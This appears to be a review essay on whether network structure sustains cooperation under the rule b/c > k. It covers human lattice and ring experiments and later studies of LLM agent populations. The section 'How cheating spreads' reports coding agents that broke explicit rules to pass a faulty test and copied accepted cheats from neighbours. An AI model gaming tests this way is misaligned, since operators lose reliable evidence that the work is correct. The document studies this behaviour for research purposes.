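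A high b/c ratio could encourage cooperation on any network, so Rand and colleagues controlled for b/c and found that whether it exceeded k still mattered. Cooperation also declined in the three favourable combinations when they shuffled positions.

Cooperators also clustered only where the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded k. Assortment averaged about 0.14 in those games and roughly zero in the others. Even 0.14 is well below the 1/(k − 1) that nearly random copying would produce, which is 0.33 with four neighbours.

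Assortment of 0.14 is too low for cooperators to earn more than defectors. A cooperator pays kc and on average receives kbA more than a defector, where A is assortment, so it earns more only if A exceeds c/b. This is 0.25 at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4 and 0.17 at a ratio of 6. Consistent with this, cooperating earned about 7 points less per round than defecting where the ratio exceeded k, a gap small enough to be chance, and about 43 points less where it did not. The experiment therefore shows that people can sustain cooperation when the ratio exceeds k, but not that cooperators earn more than defectors and spread, as the rule implies.

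The result also fits death-birth updating better than imitation updating. Under death-birth updating, which ignores a player's own score, all three favourable combinations are above the threshold, although only narrowly for four neighbours, where the threshold for 24 players is 5.5. Under imitation updating, which includes the player's own score, the threshold is at least k + 2, and only a ratio of 6 with two neighbours exceeds that. People could see their own scores, so if they were copying, it is somewhat surprising that the rule b/c > k succeeded.

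The participants were certainly doing more than copying, because they sometimes switched to a strategy that no neighbour was using. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation about 16% of the time. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators sometimes switched to defection, which breaks up clusters of cooperators. They did this 5.1% of the time where the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, and 14.1% of the time elsewhere. In a large population, switching to defection at the lower rate raises the threshold ratio to at most about 3.4 for two neighbours and 5 for four, so the three favourable combinations still exceed it.

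### Larger groups and other lattices

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already run an experiment on much larger networks, with a different result. They recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. They placed 625 students on a square lattice, with four neighbours each, and the other 604 on an uneven network, with between two and 16 neighbours each. Each round, students chose one action for all their neighbours, then saw their neighbours' actions and earnings per link.

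Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector facing a cooperator earned 10, and all other outcomes earned nothing. This isn't a donation game, because a cooperator loses nothing by helping a defector. Rand and colleagues use a more general formula to compare such games with k. If R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, T for exploiting a cooperator, S for being exploited and P for mutual defection, the equivalent of b/c is

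(T + R − S − P)/(T + P − R − S)

In a donation game, T = b, R = b − c, S = −c and P = 0, so the formula gives 2b/2c, or b/c. For the Spanish experiment, it gives 17/3, or about 5.67.

The benefit-to-cost ratio is above the threshold on both networks. On a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, the finite-population formula requires a ratio above 4.04. The uneven network had a mean degree of 3.13. Konno's condition uses the mean degree of neighbours, which was about 4.6 under the degree distribution that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues chose.

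Cooperation nevertheless fell from about 60% to 40% within a few rounds, and then slowly towards 30%. The two networks gave almost identical results, even though uneven networks had helped cooperation in many simulations. Students with many neighbours were not clearly more or less cooperative than those with few. When the same students played again with neighbours that changed every round, cooperation started low and stayed low.

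Rand and colleagues reply that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, which gives two independent observations despite the large number of students. They add that the students were younger than the players on the rings, so they may have experimented more.

The second reply is plausible because the margin was small. On a large square lattice, the threshold is about 5.6 if one update in ten picks a strategy at random, which means switching without a reason about 5% of the time. Slightly more switching would push the threshold above 5.67. In the unfavourable games, the players on the rings switched from cooperation to defection at almost three times that rate. But Rand and colleagues didn't measure how often the Spanish students switched without a reason, so this shows only that the rule could have failed in this way.

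Most earlier experiments don't count against the rule, because they didn't meet its condition. Rand and colleagues list one with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 and four neighbours, one with a ratio of 2 and an average of 3.25 neighbours, and several others. Another experiment met the condition, with a ratio of 5 and four neighbours, but the experimenters didn't tell players how the payoffs worked.

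The rule seems to have failed more clearly in a later experiment. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) ran nine sessions on a square lattice with four neighbours and an effective benefit-to-cost ratio of 5. They expected 45% to 60% cooperation, but it fell from about 50% to between 30% and 40%, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. They concluded that their results didn't support those of Rand and colleagues.

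But each lattice had only 16 players, with four neighbours each. The finite-population formula then gives a threshold of 4 × 14/8 = 7, so the theory predicts the decline seen at a ratio of 5. The Spanish experiment remains the stronger evidence against the rule, because its networks were large enough that the correction for population size hardly matters.

### What people respond to

The derivation of b/c > k assumes that success affects who gets copied. If people ignore success when they copy others, then behaviour that fits the rule needs another explanation. Whether people copy high earners therefore matters more for the theory than whether cooperation lasted in a particular experiment.

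The Spanish students seem to have ignored the differences in earnings shown on their screens, which did not predict what they did next. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. Those who had just defected were less likely to cooperate, and their neighbours' cooperation either hardly affected them or made them slightly more likely to keep defecting. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

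To rule out coincidence, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues moved each student's sequence of choices to a random position in the network, and repeated this a million times. The link to neighbours' cooperation disappeared in the shuffled data, so the original link wasn't just an effect of everyone becoming less cooperative over time.

This kind of behaviour could make network structure irrelevant to cooperation. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) modelled a population of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, based on earlier experiments. The population reached the same level of cooperation on very different networks as it did when everyone met everyone. In such a population, lowering k would not help cooperation in the way the rule suggests.

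Grujić and Lenaerts tested copying more directly by hiding neighbours' earnings in some sessions. Players saw their neighbours' actions and earnings in five sessions, and only their actions in four. The overall distribution of cooperation was similar in both conditions, but in a regression that also adjusted for the round, showing earnings lowered the odds of cooperating by about 28%. Copying higher earners would have this effect, because defectors earned more in this experiment. They also report that players tended to imitate more successful neighbours, and did so more when the difference in earnings was larger.

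The statistical evidence for an effect of information is weaker than it looks, because the regression treats each person's 50 decisions as independent. Still, the findings of the two experiments could both be correct, since people may respond mainly to their neighbours' cooperation and also take some account of earnings. Participants in the Spanish experiment saw earnings per link, while Grujić and Lenaerts showed totals.

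Rand and colleagues suggest another reason why people might follow the rule without copying anyone. A cooperator on one of their rings pays ck and gets b from each cooperating neighbour, so if b/c > k, one cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost. A person who cooperates as long as they don't lose money would then keep cooperating next to a single cooperator, but would need at least two cooperating neighbours when b/c is below k.

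This would give the same threshold as death-birth updating, but through a different mechanism. It doesn't explain the other experiments, though. In the Spanish game, cooperators could never lose money. In Grujić and Lenaerts's game, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earned 5 points, while a defector whose four neighbours all defected earned 4. If people only wanted to avoid a loss, cooperation should have been easy to sustain in both games.

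### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same rings

Han, Battu and colleagues (2025), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, repeated the ring experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that were available in 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026. The researchers ran each setting five times, with groups of eight agents in the longer games and 25 in the shorter ones. The prompts followed the instructions that Rand and colleagues gave people, with an added instruction to act like a human.

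GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time, whatever the benefit-to-cost ratio and the number of neighbours. After the first few rounds, its cooperation rate rose and fell in a two-round cycle, which didn't happen with people.

GPT-4 was partly sensitive to both the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) and the number of neighbours (k). It cooperated a lot on rings with two neighbours, especially when the ratio exceeded 2, and much less as the number of neighbours rose. Han and colleagues report that it tended to sustain cooperation when b/c was at least k, even when the two were equal, a case in which people's cooperation declined. One possible explanation, which the experiment can't confirm, is that GPT-4 compared the cost in its instructions with the benefit from one neighbour. At b/c = k, the benefit from a single cooperating neighbour exactly covers that cost.

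With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6 and two neighbours, GPT-4 cooperated more when positions were shuffled every round than when they stayed the same, while people did the opposite. If clusters of cooperators were sustaining GPT-4's cooperation, shuffling should have reduced it.

Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators with both models, whether or not the ratio exceeded k. Han and colleagues contrast this with people, saying that human cooperators earned more above the threshold. That overstates the earlier result, since Rand and colleagues found only that defectors no longer earned significantly more. The difference still matters for an operator who copies the most successful agents, because on these rings that would usually have meant copying agents that had just defected.

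Han and colleagues also gave single agents four scripted neighbours. All four cooperated for five rounds, and then one, two or three of them began to defect. GPT-4 cooperated at a high rate at first and almost stopped when three neighbours defected. GPT-4 could therefore respond to its neighbours, even though a fixed network didn't help it sustain cooperation.

Han and colleagues told the models to act like humans because they wanted to know whether models could stand in for people in experiments. This limits how far the results apply to working agents. A coding agent has a different instruction, such as to finish its own tasks cheaply, and might respond differently to the same costs and benefits.

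### Nine open-weight models on the Spanish networks

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) put language models on the two networks from the Spanish experiment. They used nine open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Each agent saw its neighbours' last actions and earnings per link, then chose between two colours that stood for cooperation and defection. The colours made the models less likely to recognise a textbook game and answer from memory.

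Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first ran all nine models on the lattice. The models cooperated at very different rates, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 cooperated the most. Versions of Meta's Llama with altered safety training also behaved differently from the originals. The researchers then chose a version of Llama 4 for the other tests because it behaved most like the students.

The table gives the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

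| Network | Students | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.37 (0.17) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 0.41 (0.16) | 0.31 (0.15) |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 0.29 (0.21) | 0.24 (0.05) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 0.32 (0.21) | 0.36 (0.09) |

The networks and payoffs were the same here, so the condition for cooperation still held. The benefit-to-cost ratio was 5.67, above the four neighbours each agent had on the lattice and the average of 3.13 on the uneven network. Yet Llama 4 agents with fixed neighbours cooperated in less than a third of rounds. Fixing the neighbours raised cooperation slightly on the lattice and lowered it on the uneven network, so there was no sign of a consistent benefit.

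The similarity to the students on the lattice comes partly from how the researchers picked the model. If they had picked Qwen3, average cooperation would have been higher. These results clearly depend on which model the agents run on, although the threshold in the rule does not.

The agents also varied much less than the students, especially on the lattice. If every agent had cooperated at random with the same 29% probability in each round, the standard deviation in their cooperation rates over the original game's 51 rounds would have been about 0.064. The Llama 4 agents had a standard deviation of 0.069, so nearly all the variation could be chance. Selection has little effect in a population whose members all behave alike, so replacing one of these agents with a copy of its neighbour would have changed very little.

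On average, agents responded to their neighbours' cooperation, often more strongly than people did. But after defecting, agents on the lattice responded in the opposite direction from the students. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ran the game 20 times and found much the same responses each time.

They also replaced a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random, because some of the original students may have played that way. Cooperation on the fixed networks then rose and fell more as it had among the students, although the agents still responded to their neighbours differently than the students did. If many students did play at random, that would support the reply by Rand and colleagues, because random choices raise the threshold.

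### Repeated play with the same neighbours

None of these experiments replaced a player's strategy with a neighbour's. Players made a new choice in every round, and those on fixed networks met the same neighbours up to 51 times. They could copy a high earner, but they could also cooperate so that a neighbour would keep cooperating with them. The second is called direct reciprocity, and the 2006 rule leaves it out.

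Shuffling doesn't separate the two explanations, because it both breaks up clusters of cooperators and prevents players from expecting help back from the person they just helped. Rand and colleagues argue that repetition alone can't explain their results, because cooperation declined at low ratios even when neighbours stayed the same. This is reasonable, but reciprocity may also work less well at low ratios or with many neighbours.

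*Direct reciprocity on graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2007) combined reciprocity with copying. Cooperators help a neighbour in the first round and keep helping only as long as that neighbour helps them. Defectors never help. After each round, a pair plays again with probability δ, so the expected number of rounds, r, is 1/(1 − δ). Two cooperators each earn r(b − c) on average over the whole game. A cooperator facing a defector loses c once, and the defector gains b once.

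After the games, players copy one another under weak selection. The table gives the benefit-to-cost ratio above which a lone cooperator's fixation probability exceeds 1/N in a large population of N players. The ratios come from Ohtsuki and Nowak's method, applied to players with four neighbours each.

| Expected rounds with each neighbour | Death-birth | Birth-death or pairwise comparison | Everyone meets everyone |
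|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | none | none |
| 1.1 | 3.44 | 22.60 | 28.00 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 3.40 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 1.27 | 1.33 |

The first row shows the original rule. With ten expected rounds, the threshold is close to 1 under every update rule, and the network hardly affects it. Reciprocity even makes cooperation possible under birth-death updating and pairwise comparison.

The death-birth threshold is 1.10 with four neighbours and 1.13 with six when the expected number of rounds is 15, the length of the online games. Rand and colleagues used only benefit-to-cost ratios of at least 2. If their players had reciprocated as in this model, cooperation should have succeeded in all the games with four or six neighbours, but it declined in most of them.

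But the players couldn't reciprocate in that way because they had to treat all their neighbours alike. To stop helping one defector, someone with six neighbours also had to stop helping the other five, while someone with two neighbours had to stop helping only one other person. Reciprocity is therefore less precise when players have more neighbours, which could produce a threshold that rises with k even if nobody copies anybody. This effect can't be separated from the effect of clusters using the experiments on rings.

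A coding agent usually doesn't face this restriction. It can refuse to check the work of a neighbour that never reciprocates and keep helping the rest, so cooperation might succeed at a benefit-to-cost ratio far below k if the agent deals with the same neighbours for a long time.

This depends on the agent keeping accurate records. Ohtsuki and Nowak also let cooperators make mistakes, more often when they have more neighbours. In a game that never ends, cooperators with ten neighbours who choose wrongly a quarter of the time need a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2.79 under death-birth updating. Those with 100 neighbours choose wrongly nearly half the time and need a ratio of 23.5. An agent that stores a log of past checks should make fewer such mistakes than a person relying on memory, but a check that fails because of a timeout could look like a defection.

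### Newer results on fixed and changing partners

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (October 2026) suggests that some language models cooperate without relying on reciprocity. Agents played 100 rounds with either a fixed partner or changing partners. Perfect mutual cooperation earned 300 points. The table compares each model's total with the average for people in an earlier experiment.

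| Player | Fixed partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 300 | 300 |
| Falcon | 293 | 285 |
| Gemma | 289 | 270 |
| Llama | 240 | 233 |
| Phi | 177 | 248 |
| People | 212 | 157 |

People earned about a quarter less when their partners changed. Four of the five models earned nearly the same in both settings, and Phi earned more with changing partners. Each model's total is for a single agent, so Phi's result in particular may be due to chance. Qwen cooperated in every round, and Falcon and Gemma almost always did.

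These models resemble the unconditional cooperators of the 2006 rule more closely than people do. That makes them easier to fit into the theory but also easier to exploit, because an agent that helps regardless of what its partner does gives a defector no reason to change. The models' behavior with other cooperative agents doesn't show how they would respond to a persistent defector.

The same pattern may extend to larger groups. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) concerns a collective-risk dilemma, in which group members must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Its title indicates that the agents cooperated without adapting. If agents don't adjust to what others do, the share of cooperators will depend mostly on which models and prompts operators install, unless some other process copies the successful ones.

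*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that scaling payoffs up or down affects how much language models cooperate. Under weak selection, multiplying b and c by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged. An operator who expressed the benefit and cost of a check in tokens instead of cents could therefore change how often agents cooperate without changing whether b/c exceeds k.

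## Populations of AI agents that copy one another

Unlike the fixed-network experiments, some studies of language-model agents let successful strategies replace others. None of these experiments varies the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) relative to each agent's number of neighbours (k) while agents copy one another and new agents join. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) came closest, because it varied b/c and added new agents in every generation, but its agents had no fixed neighbours.

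### Generations in a donor game

Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in changing pairs. One agent in each pair gives up some of its units, and the other receives twice that amount, so the benefit-to-cost ratio is 2. Agents never meet the same partner twice, but a donor sees what its partner gave in the previous round, what that partner's own partner had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. After the game, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own versions and join the next game. Each run lasts ten generations, and all its agents use the same model.

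Vallinder and Hughes ran this five times with each of three models from 2024. Cooperation rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. Two of the five Claude runs failed. In those two, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its units on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum level at the start, as it does in the models of growing networks, but five runs are too few to locate that level.

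Ratios of 1.5 and 3 gave the same pattern as a ratio of 2. The agents had no lasting neighbours, so the network rule gives no reason to expect cooperation at any of these ratios, and reputation is a more likely cause. A strategy of helping only partners with a good reputation can resist defectors if qb > c, where q is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation. At a ratio of 1.5, q has to be above two-thirds, and donors in this game could see their partner's last donation in every round but the first. When donors saw only one round of history, cooperation grew less with Claude and no longer emerged with Gemini, which is consistent with reputation being the cause. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, also found that reputation sustained cooperation, in a system where agents could add and drop partners but didn't copy strategies.

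It is less clear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. In its best run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while GPT-4o's new agents were often less generous. Cooperation could therefore have risen just because Claude tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, even if survival had nothing to do with wealth. Selection probably contributed too, because more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of that run, compared with two for GPT-4o.

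### Separating selection from rewriting

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* studies twenty agents that do arithmetic and never help one another. They all run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their prompts. When an agent goes bankrupt, the model rewrites a top earner's prompt for its replacement. One market charges agents for wrong answers, and another charges them for each token, or piece of text, they produce. Unlike the donor game, the study has a control, in which agents lose their places at random and each replacement gets a rewritten version of a random agent's prompt.

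Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that charged for wrong answers and from 38% to 67% in the control. The control's rise could be chance, but it is about half as large as the market's, so without a control, researchers could easily mistake the effect of rewriting for the effect of selection.

In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Short answers cost less and were more often wrong, so accuracy fell even though the market didn't reward wrong answers. The same could happen to coding agents that check their neighbours' work. Checks use tokens, so an operator who copies the cheapest agents could unintentionally end up with a population that makes no checks.

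Selection also made the population much more uniform. In the token market, the descendants of a single founder made up 93% of the final population on average, compared with 32% in the control. About two agents were replaced per round in both conditions, so the turnover rate doesn't explain the difference.

### Selection without a network

A population can favour cooperation at a low benefit-to-cost ratio if agents meet repeatedly. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. Twelve agents then used these strategies, and each agent played all the others. Copies of successful agents replaced other agents until all twelve were of one type, and no new types entered.

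The payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 0 for being exploited and 1 for mutual defection. By the formula that Rand and colleagues used to compare such games with k, these payoffs are equivalent to a benefit-to-cost ratio of 7/3, or about 2.33, which is below the 11 partners each agent had. Yet with equal numbers of each type at the start, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Neutral strategies narrowly won in the other two, where they almost always cooperated with each other and with cooperative strategies.

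When most agents started out aggressive, errors in play removed most of the advantage that other strategies had. If eight of the twelve agents start out aggressive and payoffs don't matter, aggressive strategies should take over the population 67% of the time. Without errors, they did so 12% to 65% of the time across the twelve combinations. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, the range was 52% to 77%.

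Large groups make reciprocity harder. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, each of 512 simulated users chooses one of three models and tells it to act either for itself or for the group. The model writes a strategy, which plays 20 rounds in randomly formed groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compares payoffs with a random peer and may copy that peer's model and instruction. The model and instruction also each have a 0.25% chance per generation of changing at random. The table shows averages from the last 100 of 2,000 generations.

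| Game | Users acting for the group: groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Welfare achieved: groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best. Copying was quite noisy, since even a user with the lowest possible payoff had only a 73% chance of copying a peer with the highest. Selfish instructions still dominated in the large groups.

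Changing the group size comes close to varying the number of partners, but it also changes the benefit-to-cost ratio. In the public goods game, contributions are doubled and split equally among the group. In a group of four, contributing 1 costs the contributor 0.5 after its own share and gives the other three a total of 1.5, a ratio of 3. In a group of 64, it costs about 0.97 and gives the others about 1.97 in total, a ratio of about 2. Group members also change at random, so cooperators can't stay together as they can on a network.

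An agent's initial success may not predict whether it spreads. *CoopEval* (2026) let the shares of different models grow or shrink with their payoffs. In one case, a version of Qwen had the second-best score when all models were equally common, but finished second-worst after the population had adapted. Success also depends on the game. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), where agents write programs to play for them, a cooperative type did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but a type that pursued only its own payoff won a coin-collecting game.

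### Written strategies on networks

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies copying among AI agents on networks. Fifty GPT-4o agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each following a strategy written as a prompt. These prompts replicated and mutated for 100 generations. Cooperation lasted on every network tested and was highest on scale-free ones. It fluctuated widely on the star network and on the complete network, where every agent is linked to every other.

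More cooperative agents also tended to have higher fitness on most networks, but not on the complete network or the star. Death-birth updating can't favour cooperation on either of these networks, among others, at any benefit-to-cost ratio. This agreement with the theory is encouraging, but the agents played repeatedly and could reciprocate, so the result doesn't test the 2006 rule. Populations prompted in French were the most volatile, those prompted in Hindi drifted towards defection, and those prompted in English kept a balanced mix of strategies.

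Scale-free networks look worse in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination* (2026), which uses a different design. De Curtò and de Zarzà put 40 agents on small-world, scale-free and random networks. Their small-world network is a ring in which each agent has about six neighbours, mostly nearby, and a few links lead further away. The payoffs were the same as Zúñiga Bolívar's, so the equivalent benefit-to-cost ratio was 2.33, well below the average number of neighbours on all three networks.

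Each agent has a probability of cooperating, which it adjusts after every round using three influences:

- Copying, with a weight of 40%: the agent moves towards its neighbours' average probability, and moves further if they score higher than it does.
- Its own payoff per neighbour, with a weight of 35%: a higher payoff makes it more cooperative.
- Advice from a language model, with a weight of 25%.

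After 30 of the 50 rounds, de Curtò and de Zarzà switched 15% of the agents to defection. In the last ten rounds, cooperation averaged about 60% on the small-world network, 55% on the random one and 46% on the scale-free one. With copying alone, it was only 11% on the small-world network. That fits the theory that pairwise comparison doesn't favour cooperation when agents have similar numbers of neighbours.

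The full rule's success is weaker evidence that cooperation can spread by copying, because the rule's second influence favours cooperation by design. A defector surrounded by cooperators gets 5 per neighbour, and the formula pulls it towards cooperating 92% of the time, even though it earned that payoff by defecting. The full rule also made little difference to the final level of cooperation, which over ten runs was 61% with the rule and 60% when agents followed only the language model's advice. It did make the population respond to the sudden defections, which hardly changed the other populations.

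The table compares the experiments whose copying rules are described above. All of them keep the population size constant, so new agents or strategies replace old ones.

| Experiment | Agents | Partners | What spreads | Source of new strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | 12 | A new partner every round | Strategies of the richest half | New agents adapt survivors' strategies |
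| *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* | 20 | None | Prompts of the top five earners | The model rewrites prompts |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | 12 | Everyone | Types with high payoffs | None |
| *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* | 512 | Random groups of 4 or 64 | Models and instructions of better-paid peers | Random changes |
| *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* | 50 | Neighbours on several networks | Written strategies | Mutation |
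| de Curtò and de Zarzà | 40 | Neighbours on three networks | Neighbours' average probability of cooperating | The language model's advice |

### How cheating spreads

In all these experiments, the researchers decided how agents copy. Vaid instead let agents decide for themselves, in the networks where 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated and 2% of the others did. The agents were solving a programming problem in which one test accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade the tricks that would pass the test, but the agents could run the tests themselves and see that a neighbour's cheat worked.

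Each of the twelve networks had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The share reached 34% on random networks and 26% on clustered ones, though the experiment had little statistical power to detect such a difference. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

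Some agents cheated without copying others. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none of those that saw no earlier work did. Some agents apparently concluded by themselves that honest work wouldn't pass.

Success and approval usually go together, but Vaid separated them by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. When agents saw the cheat listed as accepted in the team's record, 96% cheated. When they also saw a line stating that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater, 68% still did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

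Approval therefore makes copying more likely but isn't necessary for it. Agents also don't copy only high scorers, since they copied work that had earned a penalty. Most plausibly, seeing a cheat teaches agents a method, and approval makes more of them willing to use it. Approval can also increase cheating when agents have no example to copy. When agents working alone read that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that didn't read this and saw an empty team record.

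A habit of skipping checks could therefore spread because agents see it, even if it doesn't improve their scores. The theory allows for this if agents copy one strategy more readily than another, and under weak selection that difference can matter more than payoffs. But Vaid's agents gave up nothing to help their neighbours and gained nothing from their neighbours' help, so the experiment doesn't give a threshold for b/c.

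Warnings worked best before the system had approved a cheat. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. An operator who wants to stop a bad habit from spreading should therefore let agents object before any automatic check accepts the work.

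### Faithful copies and shared models

Copies of an AI agent's instructions can be perfect, while people usually change what they imitate. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) traced 2,193,119 adoptions of skill files on GitHub and found that copies almost never change when their source does. A correction to a faulty skill file therefore rarely reaches the agents that use copies of it.

Faithful copying helps cooperators by avoiding the random strategy changes that raise the benefit-to-cost threshold. It differs from exact copying, since an agent can reproduce a bad skill file word for word.

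But identical instructions can lead to different behaviour on different models. In the public goods game in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, the strategies that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for the good of the group cooperated 68% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-5.4 Mini's and 39% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's. An agent on Gemini that copies an instruction from a neighbour on Claude may therefore not acquire the same strategy.

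When many agents share a model, replacing that model can change all of them at once. De Curtò and de Zarzà ran their small-world population with four models, keeping the network and the agents' starting probabilities the same. Final cooperation was 60% with Llama 3.3, 57% with Hermes 4, and 34% with both DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3. Models differed even more in Vaid's experiments. When agents could see a cheat that had been accepted, nearly all of those on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated, while all 84 on Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rules and reported the faulty test.

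These comparisons used separate populations, but an operator could cause a similar shift overnight by changing the model behind a live population. This change doesn't happen through competition between neighbours, so the network doesn't protect cooperators from it. Suppose each of 100 coding agents has a 1% chance per day of starting to defect. If they change independently, an average of one starts each day, and it may return to cooperation by copying its neighbours. If they all change together, the average is the same, but on about one day in a hundred the whole population starts defecting, leaving no cooperators to copy.

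### Similarity as a reason to cooperate

Agents running on the same model may also cooperate because they expect to make the same decision. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which agents first read a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar their decisions were to their partner's. Six of nine models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in 70% of trials, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. Each result comes from only ten trials.

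The models' written reasoning suggests that most of them cooperated out of self-interest. If a partner is likely to make the same choice, cooperating makes it more likely that both cooperate. Some philosophers reject this argument because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, and GPT-5.4 Mini tended to reject it for the same reason.

Kundu and colleagues also define an equilibrium for agents that accept the argument. An agent that considers changing its action expects its partner to make the same change with probability x and otherwise to carry on as before. If both cooperate in a donation game, switching to defection saves c but loses b with probability x. The agent should therefore keep cooperating if xb > c, or

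b/c > 1/x

This rule has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with similarity in place of relatedness. At a similarity of 80%, the benefit need only exceed 1.25 times the cost. The number of neighbours doesn't affect this threshold in a donation game, because each additional neighbour raises the expected gain and the cost in the same proportion. But Kundu and colleagues found that similarity scores were much less effective in a game with more than two players.

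Agents could be exploited if they trust similarity too easily. Cooperation hardly depended on which test produced the similarity score, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. When the models read one another's reasoning to judge how similar they were, they consistently found high similarity. A defecting newcomer that runs on the same model, or just appears to, might therefore receive help without giving any.

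### Measured networks of deployed agents

Applying the rule to a real population requires k, the average number of connections per agent, but estimates for Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, vary widely. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, found 17,417 agents and 161,320 one-way reply links on 2 February 2026. The average agent had therefore replied to about nine others and received replies from about nine. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports an average of 4.2 connections. Its density of 0.011 implies a sample of only about 380 agents, which may explain the lower figure.

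The rule works best when agents have similar numbers of neighbours, but Hou and Ji found that the most popular tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. They also found that agents seldom returned replies, whereas the rule assumes that help can flow both ways along every link.

Hubs might still protect cooperation in a growing population if early cooperators become hubs and remain hubs. The evidence from Moltbook is mixed. Price and colleagues found that early arrivals received far more upvotes, but *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no stable set of central agents in the daily networks up to 8 February. The site was then less than two weeks old, so a stable set may not have had time to form.

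Skill registries provide better evidence about growth. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that the number of skills visible on OpenClaw's public registry nearly doubled in 91 days. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a larger marketplace, SkillsMP, grew fourfold in six months to more than 2 million listings. Both rates are about 0.8% per day. If a population of agents grew this fast and its agents copied one another once a day, it would grow by less than the 1% per round at which Gomez Portillo's thresholds hardly changed. If they copied weekly, it would grow by about 5.5% per round. But the number of agents may grow at a different rate from the number of skills.

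Copying is very uneven. Seddik found that one web design skill spread to 972 adopters through 12 generations of copies, while 64.2% of repositories had no skill in common with any other. On OpenClaw's registry, the top tenth of skills received 47% of downloads. Popular skills may be better, but downloads don't show whether agents that adopted them scored higher afterward.

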